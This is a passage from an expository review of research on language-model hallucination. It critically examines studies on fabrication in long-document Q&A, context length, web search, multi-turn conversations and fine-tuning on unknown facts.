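Each confidence is how strongly an association favours its own answer. If the two confidences are equal and the misleading association is nine times as common in the training text, the model gives the wrong answer 90% of the time. The theorem assumes that, once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of it favours neither. It therefore leaves largely unexplained why the decisive fact in the prompt has so little effect. An extension lets the prompt shift the odds by a limited amount, but the study does not measure that amount or how common the associations are in any model's training text.

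All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest version of the explanation, that models choose the more famous scientist. With high thinking, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues reply that the choice depends on how strongly a name is associated with a particular award, institution or field, not on how famous the name is. This is plausible, but they have not tested it directly. They describe their evidence as behavioural because they did not examine or change anything inside the models.

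A second part of TrapQA contains 500 questions about everyday choices. In one, an inspector is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. At least one model recommended walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. These are mistakes in reasoning from facts in the prompt, so they are hallucinations only in a loose sense. Wrong answers to the scientist questions fit the term better because they are false statements about real people.

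The errors about scientists are also hard to detect from the model alone. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, and three methods that read the model's internal states scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A program that compared the answers with the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99.

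## Document questions at 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

In Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, the errors almost disappeared when the prompt included profiles of both scientists. Giving the model more text is therefore an obvious remedy for hallucination. TechTarget's *Why does AI hallucinate, and can we prevent it?* recommends a larger context window because it lets the model consider more information at once, "which generally improves accuracy". This is sound advice when the document would otherwise be cut off. If a lease is 10,000 tokens long and the window holds 8,000, the model may never receive the clause about the deposit.

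However, once the document fits, a larger window makes no difference until people use the extra room, for example by pasting in every lease a company has signed instead of just the one they are asking about. People often take the advice to get a larger window as advice to fill it, but the evidence for filling it is much weaker.

### Documents made from a database

The largest test of hallucination on document questions is in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). Models received sets of business documents totalling about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens and answered questions about them. The method comes from *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025). A program fills a database with invented people, companies and contracts, then uses templates to turn these facts into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations.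 The documents agree with one another, so the agent who closed a lease is also the one who reported on it.

The facts are set before the documents are written, so the program has the right answer to every question and can score the responses without a human or AI judge. The models can't have memorised the answers in training, since the people and contracts are fictional.

Some questions ask for a fact in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others require the model to combine documents, for example to count the leases active in a given quarter. The rest are traps, which may ask about a person whose name sounds like the others but appears in none of the documents, or about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The right response to a trap is "Unknown" or "N/A".

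The fabrication rate is the share of traps that a model gets wrong. Roig often describes it as the rate for people and companies that don't exist, but it also includes the missing details.

The 2026 study covered 35 open-weight models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). The experiment used 172 billion tokens, nearly all input. The table shows some of the models' lowest fabrication rates across all temperatures and hardware.

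| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |

At 32K, the median model fabricated answers to about 26% of the traps, which are questions the document doesn't answer. Roig's conclusion incorrectly describes this as a quarter of all the model's answers. Most questions that people ask about a document probably have an answer in it. If 10 questions in every 100 had no answer, a 26% rate would produce two or three fabrications per 100 questions, in addition to any errors on the other 90.

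### What the tables show about length

Of the 26 models tested at both 32K and 128K tokens, 19 fabricated more at 128K and seven fabricated less. The median change was an increase of about 4 percentage points. These results support a weaker claim than Roig's conclusion that fabrication "rises steeply with context length".

Roig notes that three of the seven exceptions perform poorly in general. This is a fair reason to discount them, since a model that can no longer find anything in the documents may answer "Unknown" more often. But poor performance doesn't explain GLM 4.7, one of the more accurate models at 128K, whose fabrication rate fell from 16% to 10%.

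The evidence is more consistent at 200K, where all 11 models tested fabricated more than they had at 32K. The median increase was about 10 points, with a range from less than 1 point for a small Qwen3 model to 62 points for GLM 4.6.

Roig also reports that no model stayed below 10% at 200K, but this covers only the 11 models tested at that length. The five models with the lowest rates at 32K did not support such long inputs. The lowest rate in the study rises from 1.19% at 32K to 3.19% at 128K and 10.25% at 200K, but the first two figures belong to GLM 4.5 and the third to Qwen3 Next, whose own rate rose by only about 3 points over the whole range.

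A single model's fabrication rate can also depend heavily on the questions. In Roig's earlier study, Qwen3 Next had fabrication rates of 40.9% at 32K tokens, 9.6% at 128K and 15.2% at 200K. It seemed to improve greatly with more text, but the 32K test had only 110 questions, about 11 of which were traps. A model that consistently fails four or five of 11 traps will score about 41% however many times the test is run, because the eight runs average out the randomness in picking tokens but don't add new questions.

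A follow-up in the same study used four sets of 150 traps and measured a rate of 19.9% for Qwen3 Next. (The study gives the follow-up's document length as 32K in one place and 128K in another, but the token count fits 32K.) The 2026 study used more questions and got 7.04%. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate in all of these tests, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single percentage. GLM 4.6's rate also rose sharply at 200K in both studies, reaching 78.6% in the first, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to the choice of questions.

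There are other reasons for caution. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and another company, Signal65, donated the computing power. An AI model drafted most of the 2026 paper's text and made its tables, which Roig says human researchers then checked. Roig also notes that nobody has repeated the findings with a different method and that the study tested no closed models. These concerns don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to rely on the tables more than on the summary.

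### Finding a fact and noticing that there isn't one

A model can be good at finding facts in documents and still make up facts the documents don't contain. At 32K, using the temperature that gave it the best overall accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 53% of the traps. The next table gives each model's best result on each measure at 32K and adds two hypothetical models.

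| Model | Single-document questions answered correctly | Traps answered with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |
| Finds every fact, never abstains | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "Unknown" | 0% | 0% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts about equally well, but their fabrication rates differed by 46 points. Roig expected a model with 90% accuracy on the single-document questions to fabricate on about 10% of the traps, and treated anything above that as excess. But accuracy and fabrication rate need not add up to 100%, because they are measured on different questions, and the imaginary models show that any combination is possible.

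To find the rent in a lease, a model has to locate one passage that matches the question, but to answer "Unknown", it has to conclude that no passage does. A model that returns the closest match will do well on the first task and badly on the second. For example, when asked about a tenant who isn't in the documents, it might give the rent of a tenant with a similar name. The published results don't separate fabrications of this kind from those with no basis in the documents.

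Roig suggests that the models with low rates had training that specifically discouraged fabrication. This fits the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where those that make it decline are separate from those that push it towards an answer. But Roig didn't compare training methods, so the suggestion is a guess.

The fabrication rate also leaves out errors on questions that combine documents, since these can be counting mistakes rather than inventions, though a false total can mislead a reader as much as an invented tenant. Accuracy on these questions fell the most as length increased. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of them correctly at 32K tokens and 61% at 200K, where it still answered 82% of the single-document questions correctly.

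### Temperature and endless repetition

Roig compared temperature 0, which many developers use to make a model stick to the facts, with three higher temperatures across 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations and the lowest fabrication rate in 47%. In the rest, one of the higher temperatures did best.

The last figure doesn't support Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, because it compares temperature 0 with the best of three higher settings. If temperature had no effect, temperature 0 would have the least fabrication only about 25% of the time, by chance. A split of 47% to 53% is roughly what we would expect if fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half the cases and fell in the other half. The best setting therefore differs from model to model, as the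 temperature formula would suggest.

Temperature usually had a small effect. Overall accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points between a model's best and worst temperatures, although the gap reached 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Choosing the settings that minimised fabrication instead of those that maximised accuracy lowered the fabrication rate by at most 3.5 points at 32K tokens (for Llama 3.1 70B) and made no difference for many models.

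Temperature had a clearer effect on endless repetition, in which a model keeps generating text until it reaches the maximum response length. At temperature 0, if the most probable continuation of a phrase is the same phrase again, the model keeps repeating it, but at higher temperatures a random draw can break the loop.

| Model and context length | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
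| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

The table shows the share of responses that hit the maximum length. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.7 hit this limit 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at 1.0, which is about 2.5 more failures per 100 questions. Most models had almost no such failures at 32K.

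Endless responses are easy to notice, but eliminating them doesn't make the remaining answers true. In Roig's earlier study, raising GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 at 200,000 tokens cut the number of endless responses from 184 to 4, while overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%.

### Hardware, model and length compared

Roig also ran the same models on different companies' chips. At temperature 0 and 32K tokens, overall accuracy differed by less than 1 point between Nvidia and AMD hardware for the seven models in the main comparison, and fabrication rates differed by up to 2.6 points. Qwen3 235B fabricated at rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with the same Nvidia hardware, so some of the variation was not due to the chips. Rounding differences of the kind Thinking Machines Lab described may account for it.

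DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. At 32K tokens and temperature 0, its fabrication rate was 14.4% on AMD hardware and 6.4% on Nvidia hardware. Roig suspects the difference came from the software that ran the model, because the AMD servers used a version about two months older. If so, the software version affected the fabrication rate more than temperature usually does.

The next table puts the effects on overall accuracy side by side.

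| What changes | Difference in overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nvidia or AMD hardware, 32K | 0.2 to 0.9 points |
| Temperature | Usually under 3 points |
| Context length, 32K to 128K | Median loss of 10.4 points (26 models) |
| Context length, 32K to 200K | Mean loss of 23.9 points (11 models) |
| Best or worst of 35 models, 32K | 72.6 points |

Roig concludes that the choice of model matters more than anything else, which is true across the full list. But the 72.6-point gap is between GLM 4.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that few people would choose for this work. The seven most accurate models at 32K were all within 5 points of one another, and each lost more than 5 points when the documents grew to 128K. Someone choosing among the good models may gain more from supplying less text than from switching models.

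The same caution applies to Roig's finding that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size. Size alone isn't enough to predict the rate, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had a higher rate (49.5%) than the 8-billion one (40.0%). But rates also vary within families, so testing the exact version is more informative than knowing a model's name and size. The GLM models ranged from 1.2% to 16.3% at 32K, and the rate rose with each release from 4.5 to 4.7. Of two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, the earlier version had a rate of 57.4% and the later one 25.3%.

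### Why more text can hurt

The simplest explanation for the decline is that the model fails to find the relevant passage. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that accuracy in a simple search task fell as the text grew, but that the position of the relevant sentence made no notable difference. Chroma, which sells document retrieval software, hid a sentence at 11 different positions in long texts and asked 18 models a question that the sentence answered. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Qwen3. Earlier research, by contrast, reported that models have particular trouble with information in the middle of a long input.

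Position did matter in a different task, copying a long series of repeated words with one odd word in it. The models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came near the beginning. So position may matter more when a model has to keep track of where something is than when it only has to find it.

Passages that nearly answer the question are a bigger problem. In one of Chroma's tests, models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and a sentence hidden in the text gave the answer, "to write every week". The researchers then added similar sentences about advice from a college professor, or about the worst advice from the classmate. Adding one of these distractors lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. Two of the four distractors turned up in wrong answers more often than the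 others.

This probably explains part of Roig's results. The longer document sets had more leases, reports and evaluations of the same kinds rather than neutral filler. In the earlier study, the sets had 110 documents at 32K and 637 at 200K. When a question was about an absent tenant, the longer set therefore had many more real tenants that a model could confuse with the absent one. Because length and the number of near matches increased together, the experiments can't show how much each contributes.

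Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length can also lower accuracy without any distraction. They put all the information needed for a problem at the beginning of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. Separately, they asked the model to recite the information word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited everything for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

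Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces. One problem stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and couldn't find x3. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when the researchers blocked the model from using the filler, so that only the distance between the information and the question changed.

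Small models had the largest drops in these experiments. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematical word problems and 1 point on the multiple-choice questions, and it still added up variables perfectly. A Gemini model gained 6 points on the word problems. Length alone therefore seems to hurt stronger models, but often only modestly, at least up to 30,000 tokens. Du and colleagues did not test lengths close to 200,000 tokens.

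Another proposed cause is that models see few very long texts in training. This is plausible, and some models need adjustments to handle long inputs. Chroma had to use the YaRN method to extend the Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. But none of these studies varied the length of the training texts, which a proper test would require. A shortage of long training texts also seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, since much of the drop for the small models in Du and colleagues' experiments came within the first 7,000 tokens. Chroma says it can't explain the mechanism.

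In the same study, all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when the text made sense. One might expect random order to make the text harder to use, so this result suggests that the effect of surrounding text is poorly understood.

### Less accurate, but not always more hallucination

A model's accuracy can fall because it hallucinates more or because it abstains more. Chroma gave models 306 questions about past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did better with the short version. With the full history, the Claude models lost accuracy mostly because they declined to answer more often. In the test with distractors, the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

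A model can also make a false statement when it declines to answer. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chat history did not give the dates. This is a hallucination under the definition that requires faithfulness to the supplied text. It is less harmful than an invented number, because the user will probably go and look for the dates.

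Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, measured hallucination more directly, but their evidence is weak. They added up to 15 short passages to questions about common misconceptions and reported that hallucination rose whether the passages were irrelevant or on the topic, though some of the on-topic passages contained subtle errors. The six models had at most 8 billion parameters. The detector flagged any answer that failed one of three checks, including one for names or numbers that weren't in the reference answers, and it flagged about 80% to 90% of answers from the start. In later rounds, two different Qwen models have the same score, to four decimal places, for similarity to the reference answers. Two models would hardly ever match that closely, so the program may have been scoring the added passages rather than the answers.

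### When more text helps

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, found the opposite effect. They broke 200 Wikipedia articles into short sentences with one fact each, gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences and asked them to write about the topic. On average, about a third of the statements in the responses did not come from the supplied sentences. The researchers checked these additions against Wikipedia and found that fewer were false when the models were given more sentences. The improvement levelled off at about ten sentences.

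This is consistent with the results for long documents. Fifty short sentences are a tiny fraction of 32,000 tokens, and all were about the topic. The first few also supply facts that a model would otherwise have to recall or guess, which leaves less for later sentences to correct. The models in the experiment are old, but the scientist questions show that newer ones also benefit from relevant text.

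The models in Tao and colleagues' experiment drew mostly on the first quarter of the longer lists. This could be another position effect, or it could be because Wikipedia articles tend to begin with the most important facts and the researchers did not shuffle the sentences. A person summarising the same list might also favour the beginning.

The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers told the models to use only the supplied text, the responses contained very few outside facts. This kind of instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it doesn't make a model reliable on long documents, because the model can still take the rent from the wrong lease.

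### How much text to supply

For most questions, the best prompt contains the passages needed for the answer and little else, even if the whole document would fit in the context window. Near matches, such as earlier drafts of the same contract, are worth removing first because they do more harm than unrelated text.

Chroma made its 300-token prompts from conversations in which people had already marked the relevant parts. A search program has to find those parts itself, and if it misses one, the model will have to abstain or guess. The gap between Chroma's long and short prompts is therefore an estimate of the gain from perfect selection, not the gain from a real search program. When the search is unreliable, including a few extra pages is probably better than leaving out a relevant one.

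If the text has to be long, the model can help select the relevant parts. Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o to copy out the relevant passages, then gave it a new, shorter prompt with those passages directly before the question. This improved its results on a test of long inputs by up to 4%. The gain was modest partly because GPT-4o was already doing well.

Some questions, such as how many leases end this year, need every document. Roig suggests splitting them into questions about single documents. A model could extract the end date from one lease at a time, and an ordinary program could then count those that fall this year. This takes more requests, but it avoids long prompts and the kind of question on which accuracy fell most.

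None of these studies supports a single safe document length. On questions with no answer, Qwen3 Next was almost as reliable at 128K tokens as at 32K, while GLM 4.6 fabricated answers nearly twice as often at 128K. GLM 4.6 fabricated about 7 answers per 100 such questions at 32K and about 70 at 200K, an increase that testing only at 32K would have missed. It therefore makes sense to test the exact model with documents of the length it will receive, and to include questions that have no answer.

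## Three-turn conversations with and without web search

In Roig's tests, the documents were in the prompt. More often, people ask a chatbot a question without supplying documents, read the answer and ask something else. The model's earlier answers, including any false ones, stay in the context. If web search is switched on, the model can also query a search engine and use the results in its answer.

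Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, studied both effects with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A second language model played the user, reading the conversation so far and writing two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The tested models came out between August and December 2025, and newer models may do better.

### How the test checks a claim

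The legal questions come mostly from an existing collection and from bar exams. The research questions are based on papers published up to 2023, half of them rarely cited and half with more than 1,000 citations. The medical questions are based on published treatment guidelines. Every question, including the follow-ups, came with an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

For these three subjects, a judging program checked the answers in four steps:

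1. It extracted individual claims with their citations. The researchers sampled up to five from each answer.
2. It searched the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds.
3. It opened the pages and PDF files it found and selected the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decided whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

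Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the program checked them for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. It counted the whole answer as a hallucination if it found even one. Each model's published average therefore combines the share of hallucinated claims in the other three subjects with the share of hallucinated answers in programming.

The grading was strict enough that one wrong detail could fail a reference. For example, the program rejected a real physics article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. A source also had to support every part of a claim. Some of the statements counted as hallucinations were therefore true but had a faulty citation, so a hallucination rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the statements were false.

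Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 research claims by hand. The program agreed with them on 97% of the references and on 88% of the decisions about whether the source supported the claim. It was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search. They left out search for Google's Gemini models because the judging program couldn't open the links those models returned, and for open-weight models because their developers' services didn't offer it.

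| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 moved the same model's average only from 60.0% to 59.6%. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% at three temperatures. On this test, access to sources has a large effect on the overall rate, while the randomness in picking tokens has almost no effect.

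Most of the improvement from web search came in research and medicine, where hallucination rates without search were highest. The rate rose slightly in two cases, for Claude in programming and for GPT-5.2 in law. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that search helped in either case. The programming figures are based on 600 answers for each setting, and much of Claude's increase came from one of the four programming languages, Elixir.

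Models with web search do much better on short questions. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. That is close to the maximum, because about 3% of the answers in the test's key are probably wrong. A SimpleQA question asks for one fact, which a search engine can often find directly. An essay-like answer with a dozen cited claims requires a dozen successful searches, and the model also has to read what it finds.

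The instruction to cite may also have raised the rates without search. A model that must name a source for each claim but can't search has to cite from memory. The researchers didn't run the same questions without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

### Real sources and invented claims

One claim in the study is that SimpleQA covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is correct, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will not notice the contradiction.

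Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because a paper's title and authors are repeated in many reference lists online, while the details of its method may appear only in the full text. A model can therefore learn that a paper exists without learning much about its contents. In their programming results, the models likewise invented functions more often than packages. For example, pandas is a very common Python package, but it has no function called read_jsonl. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't measure how often any title or function appeared in the training data.

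With search on, a second reason is that the models could not open PDF files directly from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The models could confirm that a paper existed but then had to write about it from an abstract, a search result or memory.

The published failure rates for the research questions understate how well search corrected contents. With search, Claude's incorrect references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and claims without support in the source fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. But the unsupported claims apparently include those with incorrect references. The judging program was instructed to fail a claim's content whenever its reference failed, and Claude's overall hallucination rates on these questions (84.0% and 29.6%) are almost identical to its content failure rates. Subtracting the incorrect references leaves the claims that cited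 a real source correctly but misreported it.

| Model | Incorrect reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 28.1% | 45.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 48.4% |

Web search corrected GPT-5.2's references but left the share of misreported sources almost unchanged. When GPT-5.2 cited a source correctly, the source failed to support the claim about half the time (45.2 of 93.6). For Claude, search halved the share of misreported sources, and correctly cited sources failed to support the claim about a quarter of the time.

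Some of Claude's advantage may come from its choice of sources rather than from more careful reading. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and similar pages, whereas GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, which are harder to open and summarise. A researcher who needs the original papers might therefore not benefit from Claude's advantage.

The two students needed about ten hours to check such claims by hand in ten answers, because they first had to understand the papers. Few users will do this, so a correct reference can make an invented claim more convincing.

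### False references that come back

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues argue that a model's earlier mistakes become part of the text it continues from. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer to a research question reappeared later.

| Model | Incorrect references in first turn | Repeated later | Share |
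|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 223 | 21 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 331 | 21 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 433 | 16 | 4% |

Overall, 137 of 1,860 incorrect references (about 7%) reappeared in later answers, which seems too few to explain much of the rise. If the later answers contained roughly as many incorrect references as the first, nearly all of those were new. An early mistake could still cause later ones less visibly, such as when a model invents a court case and then makes claims about what the court decided.

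A model may sometimes repeat a false reference in turn three because it is the most probable answer to that kind of question, rather than because it appeared earlier in the conversation. Similarly, the package names that Spracklen and colleagues tracked often recurred in separate runs, with no earlier answers in the prompt. To separate the two explanations, researchers could delete the false reference from the conversation before asking the next question.

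The follow-up questions may also have been harder than the opening ones. The published instructions for law required the model playing the user to ask a specific question about legal precedents, cases or principles. As a conversation moves from a general rule to particular cases, the facts become more obscure. The drop in accuracy with document length is a less likely cause, because three answers are almost certainly far shorter than Roig's document sets.

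In programming, by contrast, later turns had fewer hallucinations. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case. A narrow request leaves fewer choices of package and function, so the model has less to invent. Hallucination can therefore rise or fall as a conversation continues, depending on whether later questions ask for more obscure facts or for a smaller piece of work.

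### Requests that arrive in pieces

Each HALLUHARD question is complete when the model receives it, but people often leave out details at first and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of generation task and compared the results with those from a single prompt that stated the whole request.

Every leading model they tested did significantly worse in conversation, with an average drop of 39% (the caption of the paper's first figure gives 35%). They attribute this to some loss of aptitude, which is roughly how well a model can do a task, and a large loss of reliability, which is how consistently it does so.

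Suppose a model scores 90 on every attempt at a task when it receives the full request. If it scores 60 on every attempt in conversation, it has lost aptitude. If it scores 90 on half the attempts and 30 on the other half, its average is also 60, but it can still do the task as well as before and has become unreliable. (These scores are invented.)

The second pattern is closer to what people mean by random, because the same model may succeed at a task in one conversation and fail in the next. Chance may matter most near the start. Laban and Hayashi found that a model that goes wrong in a conversation does not recover, so a small early difference can determine how the rest of the conversation goes, much as a single token determined what followed in the texts about Richard Feynman.

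However, these tests did not measure hallucination. A model that misunderstands a request may produce something useless without stating anything false, so the 39% can't be added to the rates above.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. They report that their method significantly reduced the drop across several models. If they are right, better models alone may not solve the problem, because an incomplete request can have more than one reasonable reading.

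Either account supports putting the full request into one prompt. If a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with everything the user has clarified is probably better than adding another correction. Starting over also removes earlier false statements from the context, although neither study measured how much that reduces hallucination.

### Obscure things and invented things

Fan and colleagues also ran a separate test of when models abstain, using 350 short questions. The most useful part compares real but little-known artworks and research papers with invented ones, using the same wording for both. A model might have to say who created an artwork or what year a paper appeared. The real artworks include "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, and the invented ones include "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte.

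The models hallucinated more about the real items and abstained more often on the invented ones. Any direct answer about an invented painting is a hallucination, while an answer about a real one may be correct. A model that answered both kinds of question equally often would therefore have hallucinated less about the real items. Since the models hallucinated more about them, they must have answered much more often when the item was real.

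The researchers' explanation is that an obscure real title leaves a few traces in the training data, whereas an invented one leaves no consistent trace. Those few traces may make the item seem familiar without supplying its date or artist. This resembles the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where recognising a name could turn off the model's tendency to decline. Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring also fits this pattern, because a guess about a real painting might earn a point.

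The finding seems to conflict with the 94% hallucination rate that Dasu and colleagues found for invented npm packages, but the tests differed. A name such as dotenv-vault-lite may seem as familiar to a model as the name of an obscure real package. Their prompts also asked for working code, and the package was only a means to it, whereas the questions here were about the artwork or paper itself. The models were different too. The finding therefore doesn't show that models can generally recognise what doesn't exist.

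The gap appeared in both art and research, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had only 50 questions. The programming results fit the same idea. Nearly every model hallucinated least in Python, the most widely used of the four languages tested. For example, GPT-5 without reasoning had a hallucination rate of 29% in Python and 63% in Scala.

This makes some errors predictable. Questions about a minor artist, a rarely cited paper or an uncommon programming language are more likely to produce errors than questions about well-known ones. It also means that a test that uses only invented names can make a model look safer than it is, since most people ask about things that exist.

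### More reasoning helps some models

Several of the models let users choose how much reasoning to allow. Turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. For DeepSeek V3.2, it made no meaningful difference (75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it).

Even for the GPT models, the benefit of reasoning depended on the subject. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell by 13 points on legal questions with reasoning but rose slightly on medical questions. With reasoning, both GPT models did worse in Python but better in the other three languages.

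More reasoning did not reliably add to the benefit. The next table shows results for legal questions.

| Model | Amount of reasoning | Hallucination rate | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 |
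| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 |

GPT-5.2 got most of the improvement from the lowest setting. Its higher rate at the medium setting may be noise, since the claims came from only 100 conversations. Claude's rate hardly changed.

Fan and colleagues point out that more reasoning led to longer answers with more references, which gives a model more chances to be wrong. This can't fully explain the rates, because they are shares of claims. A longer answer has a higher rate only if the additional claims are more likely to fail than the others. Even at the same rate, though, a longer answer gives the reader more failed claims. At a steady 45%, an answer with 20 cited claims contains about nine that fail the check, and one with 10 contains four or five.

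Reasoning also made GPT-5.2 abstain much more often on the short questions, especially those about obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. The researchers suggest that more "effective" thinking makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. But they don't measure effectiveness separately, so this explanation is nearly circular. The difference more likely comes from how each developer trained its model to reason, which the test can't show.

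## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Comparing finished models, as Fan and colleagues did, can't show which part of training made some hallucinate more than others. Researchers who train models themselves can change one part at a time, and several have done this with fine-tuning. Developers use fine-tuning mainly to teach a model how to respond to requests, but the example answers it is trained on also state facts, some of which the model may not have learned in pretraining.

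### The unknown-facts experiment

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know affects it. They first sorted short factual questions by how well the model already knew the answers. To measure this, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each starting with four solved examples, and recorded the model's most probable answer and some randomly sampled answers.

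| Group | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with every prompt | Not needed |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Not needed |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

The researchers then built fine-tuning sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested the resulting models on questions outside those sets. The models learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did little harm until the models learned them, after which accuracy on the other questions fell.

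The effect was large when the training set contained only unknown facts. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, the model answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly. After 50 epochs (passes through the training set), it answered 55.8%.

Across the training sets, the relationship was close to a straight line:

accuracy ≈ a + b × K − c × U

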